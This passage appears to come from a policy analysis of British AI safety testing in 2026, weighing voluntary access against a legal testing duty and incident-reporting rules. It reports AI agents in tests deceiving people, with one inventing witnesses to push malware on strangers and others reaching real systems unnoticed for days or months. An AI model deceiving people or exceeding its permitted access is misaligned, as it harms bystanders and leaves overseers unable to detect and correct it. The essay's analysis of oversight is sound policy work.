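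Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the White House then asked the leading laboratories to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Access resumed after 17 days. The interruption was separate from AISI's pause of its riskiest cyber tests after July, although the two overlapped.

### The American framework

The United States was also relying on voluntary tests. On 4 August, the day of AISI's disclosure, leaders from Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were due at the White House to discuss new safeguards, after an executive order issued on national security grounds. ITPro reported that the aim was to persuade the companies to submit their technologies to security tests, and that the arrangements would probably remain voluntary. President Trump had said the previous week that the administration was "looking at controls" but did not want to risk the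 country's lead.

Outsiders can't easily judge the result. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that the administration had declined to publish its AI security framework, and that organisations from the left and the right asked it to do so in September. "Voluntary" may also be a loose description. If a request from the White House was enough to cut off AISI, a British government laboratory, the companies presumably did not feel entirely free to refuse.

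In Congress, the sponsors of a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act cited AISI's findings. Richard Wainwright of the security company Okta wanted kill switches considered in Britain's bill too, saying "everyone wants a 'big red button' to turn off rogue AI agents." The July test is weak support for a law that requires only an off switch, because AISI could already stop its agents but for up to three days nobody knew they needed to be stopped.

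### The speech of 12 October and the bill

The government gave its fullest answer in Narayan's speech at Imperial College London on 12 October. "We will legislate wherever necessary," Narayan said, but added that the government would not "look to law alone". He made no general commitment to make testing compulsory.

He built the speech around the factory inspectorate of 1833. Parliament had already passed laws to protect children in mills, he said, but they achieved little until the state appointed four inspectors to enforce them. He meant that expertise matters as much as legislation, and he presented AISI as part of that tradition. But the comparison also weakens the case for a voluntary system, because the Factory Act gave inspectors a legal right to enter the mills, whereas AISI has to be invited.

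In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement that day, Narayan (2026) told MPs that the government could not rely on developers alone to judge and control the dangers of their own products. That is a good reason for independent testing, but it fits poorly with letting the same companies decide whether the independent tester sees their models.

He also said AISI would publish an initial view that afternoon of where it wanted progress on technical standards. Such standards would matter under either system, because a duty to test means little until someone has defined a good test.

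The most concrete proposal was to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was already before Parliament. Muncaster (2026), in *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*, reported that the changes would deal with loss of control and help identify, report and review serious AI incidents and "near misses". The government tabled an amendment on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes its purpose modestly, as helping the government understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from happening again, with consultation and secondary legislation to follow.

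Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, read the clause much more broadly. In Smith's account, ministers would gain very wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and require them to test their own models, with sanctions for those that refused. A developer could fall under the power as a critical supplier if an energy company or a data centre used its model. Smith complained that Parliament would have little more than a day to examine these powers.

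The two descriptions are compatible, since a government can take a wide power for a narrow purpose. If Smith is right about how wide the power is, a bill about essential services had brought Britain close to a legal basis for compulsory testing without a separate AI law. But ministers would still have to write the detailed rules, and a power to demand tests would not by itself create a standing duty to submit every model before release.

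### Where things stood by December

The Commons considered the Lords' amendments to the bill on 24 November, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). Six days later the government was still promising to pass it. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) said the bill would bring tougher security rules for essential services, 24-hour reporting of serious attacks and larger fines. It did not mention powers to test AI models.

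Burnham told a parliamentary committee that day that humans must always keep control of AI. He proposed four international guardrails, to be agreed during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. Under one, developers would be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and under another, independent experts could check how developers were managing those risks. He also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair. The Budget had allocated another £500 million to a package that included frontier AI testing, cyber defences, and protection for schools, hospitals and councils.

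At home, his approach to the companies was still voluntary. He asked them to be transparent and offered AISI's help with independent evaluation.

He had also asked AISI to publish a letter briefing him on the risks. In it, AISI wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). These doubts strengthen the case for examining new models closely, but they also limit what a compulsory test could establish, because a tester who doubts that current techniques will work on stronger systems can't certify that those systems are safe.

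### The case for a legal duty

The best argument for a legal duty is that it would secure AISI's access. Within about six weeks of the August report, one leading developer had skipped AISI's tests and the White House was about to interrupt them altogether. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who praise AISI's record, conclude that it can no longer take its privileged access for granted and that changing this would require legislation.

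One objection to a legal duty is that Britain has limited leverage over American companies. A British law can make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but it can't easily make a company hand over a model it doesn't sell there, and it can't overrule the White House. If the two governments made conflicting demands, an American developer would probably obey its own government and release the model late in Britain, or not at all.

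Smith thinks this would harm Britain, because it has no general-purpose AI developer of its own and needs the newest models to find weaknesses in its software before attackers do. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the European Union, relative to the United States.

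Those figures are less discouraging than Smith suggests. Britain reached 7 per cent without any law on AI testing, so a testing duty can't be the cause. If heavier regulation explained the whole gap between Britain and the EU, which is doubtful, it would affect about four more releases in every hundred. Whether that is acceptable depends on which releases are delayed and for how long. Delaying a hacking model by a fortnight disadvantages defenders in some ways, but it also gives them time to prepare.

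The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate those models themselves, whereas much of the British argument is about giving a government laboratory the right to test them. The European approach needs less co-operation between companies and the state, but it leaves the first evaluation to the company, which has the most to lose from a bad result. Anthropic's own tests of Mythos 5, for example, missed the model's readiness to deceive outsiders.

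### The case for voluntary access

Narayan argues that voluntary access had already let AISI see nearly every important Western model, and that Australia had copied the arrangement. A law would have taken years to pass and might have defined the relevant models by measures that soon went out of date.

A second advantage of voluntary testing is closer co-operation. The companies let AISI test models without their filters, and Anthropic's researchers worked closely with AISI's that autumn. A company that co-operates under threat of a fine may give the regulator only what the statute requires and send lawyers to meetings instead of researchers.

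This is a serious point, but a law need not replace co-operation. It could guarantee a minimum, such as access to the model some weeks before release with the filters off, and leave companies free to offer more. The main danger is that they would offer only the minimum. That danger is harder to dismiss because the voluntary system did not hold up through September.

Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks warned, in remarks to Muncaster, against "heavy-handed regulation that stifles UK competitiveness". That objection applies more to a broad licensing scheme than to a testing duty on the few companies that build frontier models, and Smith says none of those companies is British.

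### What a duty would have changed in July

A duty to submit models before release would not have prevented the July incident, because AISI already had the models. It would not have required the test either. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 to invited customers in June, so AISI was not testing it before deployment, and the test was meant to compare two of AISI's own cyber ranges.

AISI made the unsafe decisions about internet access and monitoring. A law that required companies to hand over more models, without setting rules for how the tester must handle them, would have led to more tests of the same kind and might have made another incident more likely.

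The same facts are also a problem for those who want testing to stay voluntary. AISI set its own safety rules for the tests, and no outside body had to approve them. The institute has since made reforms, but a later director under pressure to finish a test could relax them without breaking any law.

So the incident supports a different duty, one that binds whoever runs a dangerous test. It could require testers to take the precautions AISI adopted after July, and to tell the developer and anyone affected promptly when something goes wrong. The duty should cover AISI, the developers' own laboratories and contractors such as Irregular, because agents run by all three kinds of tester reached real systems or people that summer.

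Somebody other than AISI would have to enforce a legal duty. Britain learned this in 2007, when foot-and-mouth disease escaped from the Pirbright site in Surrey, which a government-funded laboratory shared with a vaccine company. The department that regulated work with the virus there was also a major customer of the laboratory. Enforcement later passed to the Health and Safety Executive, which had no such stake. An inspector for AI tests would need some of AISI's expertise, which is scarce. METR's review of the July incident may give an early idea of how well outsiders can do the job.

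There is still a case for compulsory access. A pre-release test in a sealed simulation might have exposed Mythos 5's conduct before June, if AISI had thought to run the right test. But access and safe testing are separate problems, and Parliament could solve either without solving the other.

### Whether reporting laws would have applied

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the natural law to consider here because Anthropic and OpenAI are both based in the state. It requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days of discovering it. The definition includes a loss of control, or tampering with a model's weights, that causes death or injury. It also includes harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion of damage. A model that deceives its developer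 to get around controls also counts if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The July attacks almost certainly fall outside all of these. Nobody was hurt, the known damage was slight, and the agent lied to a student and a volunteer, not to Anthropic. The reporting duty also falls on developers, and AISI is not one. California law therefore doesn't require anyone to report a model that invents witnesses to push malware on strangers during a test run by a foreign government.

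AISI voluntarily published its findings within seven days, less than half the time SB 53 allows. That reflects well on AISI, but voluntary disclosure can't be relied on, since another tester with the same evidence could have kept quiet.

Narayan's proposal to cover "near misses" would fit July's events much better, because the worst attack failed. Baker pointed out that the success of mandatory reporting would depend on which organisations it covered and how the law defined "frontier" and "incident". Coverage matters most here, because at the end of November the government had still only promised to review whether the bill's new rules should cover its own services. The body that ran the July test might therefore be exempt from reporting rules partly inspired by incidents like it.

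Reporting deadlines also start too late to help when nobody is watching an agent. Anthropic's January break-in went unnoticed until August, and a 15-day limit that runs from discovery would not have shortened those seven months. Baker argued for pairing any reporting duty with oversight of agents as they run, citing an OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare portal whose conduct took months to detect and disclose. AISI's prompt report in August also depended on an agent happening to use Tor.
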